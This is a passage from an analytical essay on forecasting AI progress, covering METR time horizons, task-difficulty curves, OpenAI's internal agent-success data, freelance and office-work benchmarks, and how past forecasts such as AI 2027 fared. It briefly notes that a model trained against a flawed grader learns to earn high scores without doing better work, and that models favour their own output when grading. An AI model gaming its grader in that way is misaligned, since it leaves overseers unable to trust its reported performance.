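Horizons also differ greatly between kinds of work. Kwa mentions that METR found similar horizons in mathematics, but horizons 40 to 100 times shorter for tasks that involve looking at and using a computer screen. Naam (2026), in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, also calculates far shorter horizons from companies' internal records than METR's trend implies. A horizon therefore applies to a particular collection of tasks, and no single number measures what a model can do.

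### Does every doubling count the same?

All of this assumes that longer tasks are harder for agents, which is generally true of METR's tasks. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) examines how closely difficulty follows length, using METR's results for 228 tasks and 26 models. METR assumes a straight-line relationship between difficulty and the logarithm of the time humans take, whereas this paper estimates the shape of the relationship from the data.

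The line was nearly flat between two and 30 minutes, so a longer task in that range was barely harder for an agent than a shorter one. Raising a horizon from three minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases and look identical on METR's chart. The models in the flat stretch are mostly from the GPT-4 era, and their horizons could change a lot with very little change in what they could do.

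Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute the exponential trend. They also estimated each model's ability separately, without converting it into minutes, and after rescaling, these estimates matched METR's published horizons almost perfectly. So METR's chart seems to be a good way to compare models on these tasks, but a less reliable measure of how long a task they can complete.

The flat stretch is a reason for caution about forecasts. Nobody had a reason to expect it before looking, and there could be another beyond 30 hours, where METR had no tasks. If difficulty stopped rising with length there, horizons would rise sharply with little real progress, and if it rose faster, they would stall while models kept improving. Human time has already been a poor guide elsewhere. OpenAI tested models on paid freelance programming jobs, where the fee might be expected to reflect the hours involved, and found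 no correlation between the fee and the models' success. Kwa admits to still not knowing why.

### Why success falls as tasks get longer

A simple account, which Toby Ord proposed in 2025, treats any task like the earlier 100-step example, with the same risk of a fatal mistake in every stretch. This is a constant hazard rate, and success then falls with length in the same way that a radioactive substance decays:

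P = 2^(−t/h)

The 50% horizon h is the half-life, so each further h hours of work halves the chance of success. The 80% horizon is always about a third of the 50% horizon, or 77 minutes for an agent with a four-hour horizon. METR's curve and the constant-hazard curve agree fairly well on short tasks and part company on long ones:

| Task length | METR's curve (h = 4 hours, β = 0.6) | Constant hazard (h = 4 hours) |
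|---|---|---|
| 15 minutes | 92% | 96% |
| 1 hour | 77% | 84% |
| 4 hours | 50% | 50% |
| 8 hours | 35% | 25% |
| 16 hours | 23% | 6% |
| 32 hours | 14% | 0.4% |

The account helps explain why horizons grow exponentially. Halving the risk per hour doubles the horizon. In any stretch of work that would take a human an hour (though the agent may do it in minutes), an agent with a one-hour horizon fails half the time, and one with a 27-hour horizon fails about 2.5% of the time. If developers keep cutting the failure rate by a steady proportion, horizons will grow exponentially, even if no new kind of ability appears at any particular length.

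Recovering from a mistake extends an agent's horizon as much as avoiding it. An agent that makes a serious mistake every ten hours on average has a horizon of about seven hours if it never recovers, and about 69 hours if it recovers from nine mistakes in ten. Kwa and colleagues read through failed attempts and found evidence that models had become better at recovering. A version of GPT-4 repeated an action that didn't work in 12 of 31 failed attempts, while o1 did so in only two of 32. Half of o1's failures came from giving up or submitting an answer too early.

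As a description of the data, though, constant hazard is too simple. It implies that 80% horizons should be a third as long as 50% horizons, and METR's first measurements put them nearer a fifth. A more flexible version, the Weibull curve, raises t/h to a power k:

P = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

In a Weibull curve, the parameter k sets how the risk of failure changes during a task. If k is 1, the risk per hour is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. A fivefold gap between the 50% and 80% time horizons corresponds to a k of about 0.7. When METR compared ways of fitting its data in March 2026, a Weibull curve predicted results on unseen groups of tasks about as well as METR's own curve.

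Some tasks suit an agent and others of the same length don't, as GPT-5's results show. Mixing tasks with different constant risks always produces an average curve that flattens out like this, because the very long tasks that still go well are mostly the ones that suited the agent from the start. The flattening therefore doesn't show that agents get more careful as they go. A buyer who could tell in advance whether a task suited the agent could forecast the result much better than the average curve allows.

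### When a long project is many short ones

A task's length measures its difficulty only if the task can't be split into independent parts. METR wouldn't count a thousand one-hour mathematics problems as a 1,000-hour task, since a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like debugging a complicated system, where each repair exposes a new fault that only someone who remembers the earlier attempts can understand.

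Ajeya Cotra, who now works at METR, argues that very long projects split into shorter ones, so the time horizon may become less meaningful as it grows. A year-long software project is mostly a collection of features, tests and repairs that each take days or weeks, plus decisions about how they fit together. If almost none of these pieces takes longer than 100 hours, an agent that could handle pieces of that size and plan the project could do projects of any length. Its measured horizon might go from 100 hours to several years with hardly any improvement in the agent.

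If this is right, the extrapolated figure of 2,700 hours doesn't describe a distinct level of ability, and a forecaster who waits for it will be late. But splitting a project doesn't by itself make it easier. An agent with a 16-hour horizon and a constant chance of failing in each hour of work would complete a 160-hour project about once in a thousand attempts. Splitting the project into ten 16-hour pieces leaves the odds the same, because the agent has a 50% chance on each piece and must get all ten right.

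Checking each piece before starting the next can raise the chance of finishing all ten to about 92%, if a reliable test catches every failure, the agent may try each piece up to seven times, and each try has an independent 50% chance of success. If the agent fails one of the pieces every time, as GPT-5 did with a third of the tasks near its horizon, more tries won't help and a person has to step in.

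The plan can also fail if a project that looks like ten separate pieces has a design fault running through all of them, so that each piece passes its tests but the whole doesn't work. We can't tell from METR's tasks how often this happens in year-long projects, because each task is self-contained and most projects of that length involve other people. Kwa asks whether an AI with a three-year horizon would be able to replace a person who gets regular feedback from a manager, or would have to do the whole job alone. This can't be determined from METR's data, because the tasks include no back-and-forth with a human.

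## Does progress on automatically checked tasks carry over to other work?

Most of the trends described so far come from verifiable tasks, where a program can check the result quickly, but little office work can be checked this way. No program can check whether a lawyer gave good advice or a scientist picked the right experiment, and even the client or the laboratory may not find out for years. A forecast of broad competence therefore depends on whether progress also extends to work that only people can judge.

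### Why the two could come apart

Reinforcement learning needs a score for every attempt. A developer can have a model try thousands of repairs to a program overnight and score them with the program's own tests. Scoring a single choice of a new research direction, an example that Newsroom America gives, may take a team of people several months. Developers can pay experts to grade such choices or use another model as the grader. But experts are slow and often disagree, and a model trained against a flawed grader gets better at earning high scores, which doesn't always mean doing better work.

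Benchmark designers tend to choose tasks that can be checked automatically, because they too need an easy way to score answers. Naam describes a selection bias towards clear-cut problems over messy ones, even within computer science. So researchers tend to measure progress on the tasks where models improve fastest. Epoch AI similarly warned in its study of acceleration that progress may not have sped up on tasks that are harder to check.

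Even a task that looks easy can depend on context that no benchmark supplies. Ho (2025), in *Where's my ten minute AGI?*, asked why people still wrote their own emails if agents could already do hour-long tasks. Part of the answer was that a model can write a good email but lacks information such as what was said at last week's meeting or which offers the sender would turn down. Users' complaints sometimes suggest a gap of this kind, though they are only anecdotes. The day after Google unveiled Gemini 4, Schoon (2026), in *Google stands by Gemini 4 performance as some claim it 'struggles'*, reported claims that it did worse in real use than its scores implied, but Google disputed them.

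There are still reasons to expect some carry-over. Better pretraining improves a model's predictions on every kind of text, including legal advice and research plans. Much of the work that depends on judgment also has checkable parts, such as the calculations in a consultant's report. And a model that has learned to look for its own mistakes in algebra might also look for them in other work.

### Tasks that call for judgment

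The judgment-heavy tasks in METR's November 2026 update matter for automating AI research. In one, models designed new tests of AI systems, and METR's researchers scored the designs. According to Newsroom America, the researchers considered none of them useful. In another, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

The same account reports that models have improved at designing evaluations. METR calls newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" at this task, whereas a year ago models were "clearly below the bar". This seems slightly inconsistent with the finding that none of the designs was useful, unless usefulness is a higher standard than the bar. METR also specializes in designing evaluations, and many skilled people from other fields would probably fail to impress its staff.

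Ratings like these have no unit, so nobody can calculate a doubling time from them. We know that models crossed a threshold within a year, but not whether they improved faster or slower than on programming tasks. METR's Matt Putz expects trends on hard-to-verify tasks to remain difficult to establish.

The evidence is currently very lopsided. When METR (2026) assessed Claude Mythos 5.1 before its release, Anthropic supplied the model's scores on 212 benchmarks, while METR ran only a few tests itself. One of these tests, Sunlight, has an agent carry out open-ended research and write a report on it. Another, Language Model Conceptual Argumentation, tests conceptual reasoning.

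### The jobs that OpenAI's researchers hand over

Researchers at AI companies delegate real work to agents every day, and their records avoid the selection that goes into a benchmark. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) uses such records to estimate how often agents finish a job without human help. EconoTimes' *OpenAI Finds Coding Agents' Estimated Success Rates Vary by Task* (2026) gives these figures:

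| Estimated human time for the job | Finished without help, March 2026 | Finished without help, October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 to 4 hours | 23% | 46% |
| 4 to 8 hours | 13% | 35% |

In seven months, the share of jobs that agents finished without human help doubled to 46% for the shorter jobs and nearly tripled to 35% for the longer ones. The remaining jobs were not all failures, because they include those that agents finished with help. In September, Fortune (2026) reported OpenAI's finding that more than half of the successful tasks of four to eight hours had needed at least one human intervention. If that was still true in October, the 35% that agents finished alone would be less than half of all successes, so agents would have finished more than 70% of the longer jobs with or without help.

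Success also varied widely with the type of job. Between August and mid-October, agents working alone succeeded 79% of the time at watching training runs for problems, but only 25% of the time at writing the code that runs finished models for users. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) describes the second result as failing 75% of complex coding tasks. That overstates the problem, because agents may have completed some of those tasks after a hint from a person.

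Agents did far worse at writing code than at noticing that a training run had gone wrong, although reinforcement learning should suit coding best. The results therefore don't fit a simple division between checkable work and judgment. A likely reason is that code for serving models has to be fast, run across many machines and fit into a large private system, and tests may catch only some of its faults. If so, forecasters can't assume that progress on software benchmarks carries over even to all software.

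The figures contain little evidence about research judgment, because researchers seldom delegate it. Help Net Security's *OpenAI just hit a milestone on the road to self-improving AI* reports that high-level planning remained rare among the jobs that OpenAI's agents did between January and August 2026. Google's safety report *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026) concludes that some components of the company's AI research are becoming automated but that people remain involved, and it finds no significant acceleration of the research process as a whole.

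### Are benchmark horizons 33 times too long?

Naam compares the companies' internal results with the time horizons that benchmarks imply, at 80% success. The benchmark-implied horizon is a model's score on the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) converted into a METR time horizon. For the models that the companies were using, the benchmark-implied horizon was 33 times the horizon in OpenAI's data and 41 times the horizon in Google's.

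The gap is much larger for the best models available on 1 September. The same conversion gives them an 80% horizon of 26.7 hours, which is 133 times OpenAI's internal horizon and 177 times Google's. These ratios imply internal horizons of about 12 minutes at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Naam also argues that the gap is growing, because OpenAI's internal horizon rose far more slowly than the benchmark trend between June and October.

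That is a serious challenge to reading METR's chart as a forecast of office work. Naam lists three objections from critics: the ECI may be the wrong measure, Anthropic may be far ahead of OpenAI and Google, and some of the delegated tasks may be impossible.

It is implausible that error in the index alone explains the 33-fold gap. The best models have gained about 14 ECI points a year while horizons doubled every 3.6 months, so one doubling corresponds to roughly four points. The gap is about five doublings, which means the index would have to overrate a model by about 21 points, or a year and a half of progress.

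The conversion seems to inflate the larger ratios. Kinniment and colleagues measured 50% horizons of up to 27 hours for public models in November. If 80% horizons are still about a fifth as long, the best models have an 80% horizon of a little over five hours, not 26.7. That is about 27 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, instead of 133 times.

The ratios of 33 and 41 compare each company's models with what those models' own scores imply, so a rival's lead can't explain them. Anthropic's staff might still get better results from their agents than OpenAI's do. Outsiders can't check this because Anthropic has not published comparable data. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative.

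METR published an overall estimate, which Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, summarises as capabilities advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. But part of the support for that estimate comes from the ECI, the kind of measure Naam distrusts.

The objection that some real requests are impossible is stronger. METR tries to make sure that its tasks can be done, but an employee may ask for something no agent could deliver, for example because the request is unclear or the agent lacks access to a file. If a fifth of all requests were like that, no agent could succeed more than 80% of the time, and every agent's 80% horizon would be zero, however capable the agent was.

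OpenAI's four percentages are enough for a rough calculation of how much this matters. If we treat the two groups of jobs as lasting 2.8 and 5.7 hours (the middle of each range on a logarithmic scale), we can fit METR's curve through them for each month. The last two rows of the table assume that a fifth of the jobs in each group were impossible and give horizons for the rest:

| | March 2026 | October 2026 | Implied doubling time |
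|---|---|---|---|
| 50% horizon, all jobs | 51 minutes | 2.2 hours | 5 months |
| 80% horizon, all jobs | 13 minutes | 16 minutes | 19 months |
| 50% horizon, without impossible jobs | 1.2 hours | 4.1 hours | 4 months |
| 80% horizon, without impossible jobs | 19 minutes | 44 minutes | 6 months |

The 16-minute figure is close to the 12 minutes that Naam's ratios imply, and the second row is consistent with Naam's claim that the 80% horizon has hardly grown. However, the 50% horizon rose quickly in the same data, at a pace close to METR's. If a fifth of the jobs were impossible, the 80% horizon also grew fairly quickly, but nobody has published the true share of impossible jobs. The 80% figures are also less reliable than the 50% figures because they come from extrapolating a curve from jobs that take two to eight hours down to jobs that take minutes.

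Removing jobs also changes the size of the gap. METR's 27-hour horizon is about 12 times OpenAI's 50% horizon when all jobs are counted, and about seven times when a fifth of them are removed. At 80% success, the ratios are about 20 and seven.

### Two ways of timing people, and a changing mix of jobs

A sevenfold gap might come entirely from how METR and OpenAI measure human time. METR times newcomers, whereas OpenAI's estimates presumably refer to somebody who knows the company's code. In METR's small comparison, newcomers took five to 18 times as long as regular staff. If the same were true of OpenAI's projects, a job that takes one of its researchers three hours might take METR's contractors 15 to 54 hours.

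Much of the difference in level could therefore come from impossible tasks and from whose working time is used to measure task length. That would make METR's horizons less wrong, but it wouldn't help employers, because their staff already know the job and an agent that starts each day as an able newcomer is less useful than one that remembers the project.

Changes in what staff delegate are a greater problem for estimating the pace. Suppose an agent's success rate stays at 79% on monitoring jobs and 25% on coding jobs. If monitoring grows from a fifth of the jobs to three fifths, the agent's overall success rate rises from 35.8% to 57.4%. That rise of about 22 points is nearly as large as the 23 points OpenAI found on its shorter jobs, although the agent has not improved.

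The mix of tasks could also have shifted toward harder work as people learned to trust agents, in which case success rates would have risen by less than ability did. Help Net Security reports that OpenAI's researchers were assigning more complex and longer-running tasks in 2026. *The Shift to Agentic AI*, by Johnston, Holtz and colleagues, reports a similar change outside the company among individual users of Codex, OpenAI's tool for delegating work to agents. The share who submitted at least one request that would take an experienced person more than eight hours rose nearly tenfold in the first half of 2026.

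Sorting jobs by length removes part of this effect, but a three-hour job in October may still be harder than a three-hour job in March. OpenAI cautioned that its comparison does not isolate changes in capability. It could isolate them by saving a sample of the March jobs, with the files as they were then, and giving those same jobs to each new model.

### Freelance projects and office work

All of these jobs are AI research, and most of the work is done on computers and in code. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika et al., 2025) covers a wider range of work. It gives agents 240 freelance projects that clients had paid for, including animation, product design and architecture. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours. Human evaluators compare the agent's work with the professional's and decide whether a reasonable client would accept it as at least as good.

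In October 2025 the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. Thirteen months later, Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2 at high effort, in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This is probably the best evidence that rapid progress extends beyond tasks that a program can grade, because people judge the work and most of the projects have little to do with mathematics.

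The results on freelance projects need some qualification. Anthropic's own table gives only about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so half of the latest score depends on a single new model. Once a test becomes well known, developers can also train on similar projects, which would raise the score without showing that skills had carried over from programming. Freelance projects also suit agents better than most jobs do, because the client writes a complete brief and receives a finished file without any meetings.

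OpenAI's *GDPval* (2025) covers more occupations, 44 in all, with tasks written by experienced professionals. Experts compare a model's work with a person's without knowing which is which. In the first results, they judged the best model's work as good as the human's or better in nearly 48% of cases. The Remote Labor Index, published within weeks of those results in autumn 2025, also uses human judges to test AI systems on professional work, but the best system scored 2.5%.

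The two benchmarks test different kinds of work, which explains much of that difference. GDPval tasks mostly require documents, spreadsheets and slides, which language models can produce in one go from the files supplied. The Remote Labor Index includes many projects in which an agent must produce and inspect video, sound or three-dimensional designs. Neither percentage describes office work in general, and a forecaster who had seen only one of them would have badly misjudged AI's abilities.

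A high score doesn't guarantee use, either. GDPval results have a correlation of only 0.34 with growth in usage, so they account for about 12% of the variation. The test may miss what matters at work, but the correlation could also be weak because adoption depends on prices, habits and rules. Johnston and colleagues found that in early 2026 Codex use grew fastest outside its original audience of software developers. Within OpenAI, the median employee in a legal role generated 13 times as much text with its tools in June as in the previous November, and the median researcher more than 50 times as much. These figures don't measure the quality of the text.

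### Work that somebody has to accept

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI gave six recent models tasks drawn from its own research and graded the results by hand against the standard it expects of employees. No model met that standard on any task, although two Claude models reached a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65% against the standard and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 17 points higher, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch's benchmark index, the ECI. Epoch's staff could therefore see a large difference that does not show up in the index, but one organisation's tasks might happen to suit one company's models.

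An editor may still have to send back a report that is 82% right, which is about Fable's average. In research tasks, the models tended to reuse existing ideas, stick with their first attempts and have trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better human work. If developers used models with this preference to grade work that can't be checked automatically, they would reward the weaknesses that training should remove.

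Reliability is a problem even on easy questions. *Humanity's First Exam* (Kelly et al., Google, 2026) collects 544 questions that people find easy, built from ones that some model had already got wrong. The five best of 18 models answered 96% to 98% correctly on a single try. The average fell to 86% when models had to be right every time, over repeated tries and close variants of each question.

If the models had a few hopeless questions and were dependable on the rest, the stricter rule would have made almost no difference. The fall to 86% means that they slipped at least once on about one question in seven. Scattered errors are more trouble for a user than concentrated ones. Someone who knows that an agent can't read charts can check only the charts, but someone whose agent is occasionally wrong about anything has to check everything. (The errors weren't wholly scattered, since visual perception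 accounted for 73% of the wrong answers, and extra reasoning helped far less there than with text.)

### Is other work behind, or improving more slowly?

A lower level of performance and a slower rate of improvement affect forecasts very differently. The table below shows how long it would take an 80% horizon to reach 167 hours, a month of full-time work:

| 80% horizon now | Doubling time | Time to reach a working month |
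|---|---|---|
| 5.4 hours, from METR's tasks | 3.6 months | 1.5 years |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's jobs | 3.6 months | 2.9 years |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's jobs | 6 months | 4.9 years |
| 12 minutes, from OpenAI's jobs | 19 months | 15 years |

If real work is 27 times harder but AI progress on it is just as fast, the milestone arrives less than a year and a half later. If real work is 27 times harder and progress is as slow as in the last row, the milestone moves to the 2040s.

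Large differences between domains in the length of time horizons are well established. Ho recounts Tamay Besiroglu's point that a similar analysis of chess would have given the computers of the early 1990s horizons of hours or days. METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* (2025), which compared existing benchmarks, found the far shorter horizons for computer use mentioned earlier.

The same comparison found that computer use was improving at about the same rate as software and reasoning, where horizons doubled every two to six months. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, at about 0.6 doublings a year. That is a reason not to assume the same rate for every domain, although driving is a physical task with a very low tolerance for error. METR's Thomas Kwa commented on Ho's essay that both the level and the rate varied significantly between domains. When another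 reader suggested that performance would improve more slowly on benchmarks closer to economic output, Kwa predicted that these benchmarks would be harder by a constant factor but that performance on them would improve at similar rates.

Some later evidence fits that prediction. *WeirdML Time Horizons* applied METR's method to WeirdML's unusual machine-learning problems, using language models to estimate how long people would need. The time horizon rose from 24 minutes for GPT-4 to 38 hours for Claude Opus 4.6. The latter is about three times METR's figure for the same model, but the doubling time of 4.8 months was close to METR's for the same years. However, a program also scores these tasks, so the results extend the trend only to another kind of automatically checked work.

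The evidence is less consistent for work that people judge. On the Remote Labor Index, the odds of success (successes divided by failures) rose about 27-fold in 13 months. On OpenAI's two-to-four-hour jobs, they roughly tripled in seven months, which would be about sevenfold over 13 months. Both results suggest progress, but they don't establish a common rate. There is no measured rate for the judgment tasks at METR.

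The biggest unknown for forecasts of automation is how far dependable performance lags behind, because employers mostly need the 80% horizon or a stricter one. In OpenAI's data, the estimated doubling time for that horizon ranges from six to 19 months, depending on how many of the delegated jobs no agent could have done. OpenAI could narrow this range by asking its researchers to review a random sample of the failures and mark the jobs that were impossible for the agent.

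## How accurate have forecasts based on these trends been?

Enough forecasts based on these trends have now reached their target dates to be compared with results. Most extended ten to eighteen months ahead. The oldest extended up to four years ahead and was by far the least accurate.

### Mathematics scores that came three years early

In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at the University of California, Berkeley, paid forecasters on the prediction platform Hypermind to predict AI's best scores on several benchmarks over the next four years. The benchmarks included MMLU and MATH, a set of competition problems on which the best model then scored 6.9%. The forecasters used their own judgment of past scores and trends rather than a single formula.

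*AI Forecasting: One Year In* (Steinhardt, 2022) compares forecasters' predictions with actual results on AI benchmarks. Their median prediction for MATH in June 2022 was 12.7%, and they didn't expect a score above 50% until 2025. Google's Minerva model scored 50.3% at the end of June 2022. On MMLU they predicted 57.1%, but DeepMind's Chinchilla had already reached 67.6% that spring. Steinhardt had expected even slower progress than the forecasters did.

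MATH was only a few months old in 2021, so the forecasters had hardly any trend to extend. Google also used methods that had not contributed to earlier scores. It trained an existing language model further on mathematical text, had the model write out its working, and took the most common of its many answers.

### Six ways to forecast a benchmark

Forecasters can backtest a method, which means fitting it to older models and scoring its predictions for newer ones, instead of waiting years for new results. *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities* (Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues, 2025) backtested six methods using 38 models and six benchmarks of knowledge, reasoning and instruction following.

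Each method starts from either a model's training compute or its release date. Two of the methods fit an S-shaped curve straight from that input to the benchmark score. The other four first predict a general measure of ability with a straight line, then turn ability into a score with an S-shaped curve:

ability = c × input + d

score = σ(e × ability + f)

Here σ is the same S-shaped function as in METR's time-horizon curve, and c, d, e and f are fitted constants. One measure of ability was the first principal component of the models' benchmark scores, the general factor that Ruan and colleagues had found. The other was the Elo rating from Chatbot Arena, a website where people pick the better of two models' answers. Under the standard Elo formula, a model rated 100 points above another should win about 64% of such comparisons.

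Pimpale and colleagues sorted the models by release date into four groups of about equal size. They predicted each group from all the earlier ones, much as Epoch AI did in its study of acceleration, and counted only the errors on record-setting models. The typical errors, in percentage points, were:

| Ability measure in between | Starting from training compute | Starting from release date |
|---|---|---|
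| None | 11.9 | 12.5 |
| Elo rating | 19.7 | 9.5 |
| First principal component | 10.5 | 8.2 |

The two best forecasting methods both started from the release date. Record-setting models generally benefit from the largest budgets and the best training methods of their time, so their release dates are a proxy for both, whereas training compute doesn't account for improvements in methods. The date is less informative for models in general, because a company may release its largest model and its cheapest one on the same day. In a separate test that covered all 38 models, release date predicted scores less accurately than training compute did.

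These error figures are rough, since there were few record-setting models and some of the test periods lasted only two months. Pimpale and colleagues acknowledged that they had little evidence about longer forecasts.

### The predictions for January 2026

For their actual forecasts, Pimpale and colleagues predicted Elo ratings from release dates, then benchmark scores from Elo ratings. This method came second in the backtest, but nearly every leading model had a public Elo rating, whereas companies had mostly stopped publishing training compute.

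They made separate forecasts for agents with simple software around the model and for the best results anyone reported. The difference was large at the time. Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved about 33% of SWE-bench Verified with their simple set-up, which gave it two command shells and a file editor, and 62.2% with the best public set-up.

| Benchmark | Forecast, simple set-up | Forecast, best set-up | Best reported result |
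|---|---|---|---|
| SWE-bench Verified (software faults) | 54% | 87% | 81% at the end of 2025 |
| Cybench (hacking exercises) | 55% | 66% | 76.5% in autumn 2025, with ten attempts per exercise |

*Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (AI Futures Project, 2026) reports the SWE-bench result, and *Building AI for cyber defenders* (Anthropic, 2025) reports the Cybench result for Claude Sonnet 4.5. The best-case forecast was six points too high for software and probably too low for hacking, although the ten attempts allowed on Cybench were generous.

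The trend was clearly useful, since a forecast of no change from about 62% would have missed the SWE-bench record by 19 points. It was also slightly more accurate than people's judgment. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* analyses a survey in which the median respondent expected 88% by the end of 2025, about 7 points too high.

The forecast for simple set-ups seems to have been much further off. Epoch AI measured 77% for Claude Opus 4.5 with its own software, which was probably better than the set-up Pimpale and colleagues used, but hardly by enough to explain the 23-point gap. Pimpale and colleagues had expected elaborate software to keep adding about 33 points, but by the end of 2025, reinforcement learning had trained models to do much of what that software used to do. They had warned that their forecasts might be too low because almost all of their data came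 from before reasoning models.

Their third forecast was an average score of 0.73 on RE-Bench, a set of machine-learning research problems on which a score of 1 matches a human expert. This is hard to grade because METR, which built RE-Bench, merged its seven problems into the time-horizon tasks. Each attempt at those tasks counts as a success or a failure, so the results can't be compared with 0.73.

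### Time horizons at the end of 2026

METR's first paper on time horizons, from March 2025, gave two growth rates that could be used as forecasts. Starting from Claude 3.7 Sonnet's 59 minutes, the longest horizon would reach about eight hours by 20 November 2026 at the long-run doubling time of 212 days, or about 67 hours at the faster pace since 2024, a doubling every 104 days. The longest horizon in METR's new results, which Kinniment and colleagues published on that date, was 27 hours, well between the two forecasts.

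Three later forecasts were for the end of 2026:

| Forecaster | Made | 50% time horizon at the end of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| METR staff | Late 2025 | 68% chance of more than 16 hours, 29% chance of more than 32 |
| Ajeya Cotra | January 2026 | 24 hours, with a 60% chance of 15 to 40 |
| Ajeya Cotra | March 2026 | More than 100 hours |

The staff forecast comes from a rough poll with 10 answers to one question and 12 to the other. Interpolating between the two thresholds gives a median forecast of about 22 hours. That looked bold when the best measured model had a horizon of 2 hours 42 minutes, because the horizon would have to double about every four and a half months to reach it.

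In January, Cotra forecast a horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year. Starting from Claude Opus 4.5's horizon of about five hours, the trend since 2019 implied a little under 20 hours, and Cotra raised this because the recent pace might be faster. Measured against 27 hours, Cotra's forecast was very accurate, and the staff's was nearly as accurate. At the current pace, the horizon would reach about 35 hours by the end of December, but whether it passes 32 depends on what companies release in the last few weeks of the year.

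Cotra abandoned the January forecast within two months, after METR estimated a 12-hour horizon for Claude Opus 4.6. Cotra thought it implausible that agents would still fail half of all 24-hour tasks after ten more months of fast progress. The new guess of over 100 hours now looks several times too high. Yet the assumed pace was about right, since a 12-hour horizon in February that doubles every 3.6 months reaches about 96 hours by the end of December.

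The problem was the starting point, because a 12-hour horizon in February should have grown to about 70 hours by mid-November, not 27. Either the February estimate was too high, which is quite plausible given its very wide interval, or METR's new tasks are harder for agents than the old ones. Probably both are true, since Newsroom America reports that METR added much longer tasks and more open-ended ones.

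These forecasts can't be scored precisely because the tasks changed. METR's staff had foreseen this, giving only about a 60% chance that their questions would have a clear answer. If the human times for the new tasks are off by the factor of 2.3 that ErnestScribbler considered, the true horizon could be as low as 12 hours or as high as 62. The January forecast would have been too high if the horizon were 12 hours, but the March forecast would be well above the result even at 62.

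### A surge that came later than expected

Within about a year, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research both overestimated and underestimated AI progress. At the start of 2025, Greenblatt thought it plausible that reinforcement learning would bring very fast progress, with horizons of eight hours by August. GPT-5 came out that month with a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes.

In *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)*, Greenblatt (2025) lowered the estimated chance that AI would fully automate AI research by the start of 2029 from about 25% to about 15%. The estimate for the start of 2033 fell only from 50% to 45%. Greenblatt noted that horizons had doubled about every 135 days in 2025 but suspected that this reflected a one-time jump, and forecast a doubling about every 170 days for the next two years.

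Extending that pace from GPT-5's time horizon gives 15 to 16 hours by 20 November 2026, compared with METR's figure of 27 hours. The surge Greenblatt had expected in early 2025 came later, after Greenblatt had come to think it less likely.

The early 2026 forum post *METR Time Horizons* similarly argued that growth of about tenfold a year would probably slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning took up a large share of compute spending. A doubling every 3.6 months is almost exactly tenfold growth a year, so there was no sign of a slowdown by November 2026. The forecast could still come true in 2027.

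Greenblatt also revised a more specific expectation in 2026. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* compares METR's tasks with software jobs that are easy to check. Greenblatt had expected time horizons to be about four times as long on these jobs as on METR's tasks, but they turned out to be around 20 times as long. Agents could therefore have passed a 100-hour horizon on such jobs long before they did on METR's tasks. Cotra had drawn the same distinction in March and made the 100-hour forecast only for METR's kind of task.

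### AI 2027 against events

In April 2025, the AI Futures Project published *AI 2027*, a detailed scenario in which AI systems take over programming at a leading company in early 2027, then rapidly improve themselves and reach superintelligence by the end of that year. The scenario gives many figures for specific dates, so readers can check it as events unfold.

The AI 2027 scenario was faster than its writers expected even when it came out. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, by one of the contributors, explains that project leader Daniel Kokotajlo had already moved his median date for an intelligence explosion from 2027 to 2028. The article suggests reading the scenario as about the 80th percentile for speed. That means events should run slower than the scenario about four times in five, so if they lag somewhat behind it, that doesn't count heavily against the team's judgment.

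| Prediction | In the scenario | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best SWE-bench Verified score in mid-2025 | 85% | 74.5% |
| Leading company's yearly revenue rate in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company worth $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leader's margin over other US companies in late 2025 | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Best Chinese models' lag in mid-2026 | About 6 months | About 4 months |

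The worst early miss was on SWE-bench. According to the project, the record was 72% when the scenario came out, so it rose by 2.5 points instead of the predicted 13.

The accuracy of the time-horizon forecast depends on which curve we use. A reader pointed out in *tdko's Shortform* (tdo, 2025) that the AI Futures Project's chart showed an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025, while GPT-5's was 25 minutes in August. The project later found an error in the chart. Actual progress ran at 66% of the pace on the chart, but at 104% of the pace in a typical run of the underlying model that reached the same milestones as the scenario. Both curves are much more optimistic than OpenAI's and Google's records of real jobs. Naam puts the scenario's 80% horizons at more than 110 times those in the companies' records.

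In February 2026 the project estimated that events had moved at about 65% of the scenario's pace overall. The forecasters graded themselves, and the figure depends on how they averaged. Taking all 15 predictions individually instead of by category gives a mean of 75% and a median of 84%. Seven of the 15 concern computing power, which mostly grew on schedule.

In *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) raised the estimate to between 70% and 90% in August. Progress may have sped up, but they had also dropped predictions whose dates had passed, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. This removed one of the worst misses, which would have raised the estimate even if progress had not sped up.

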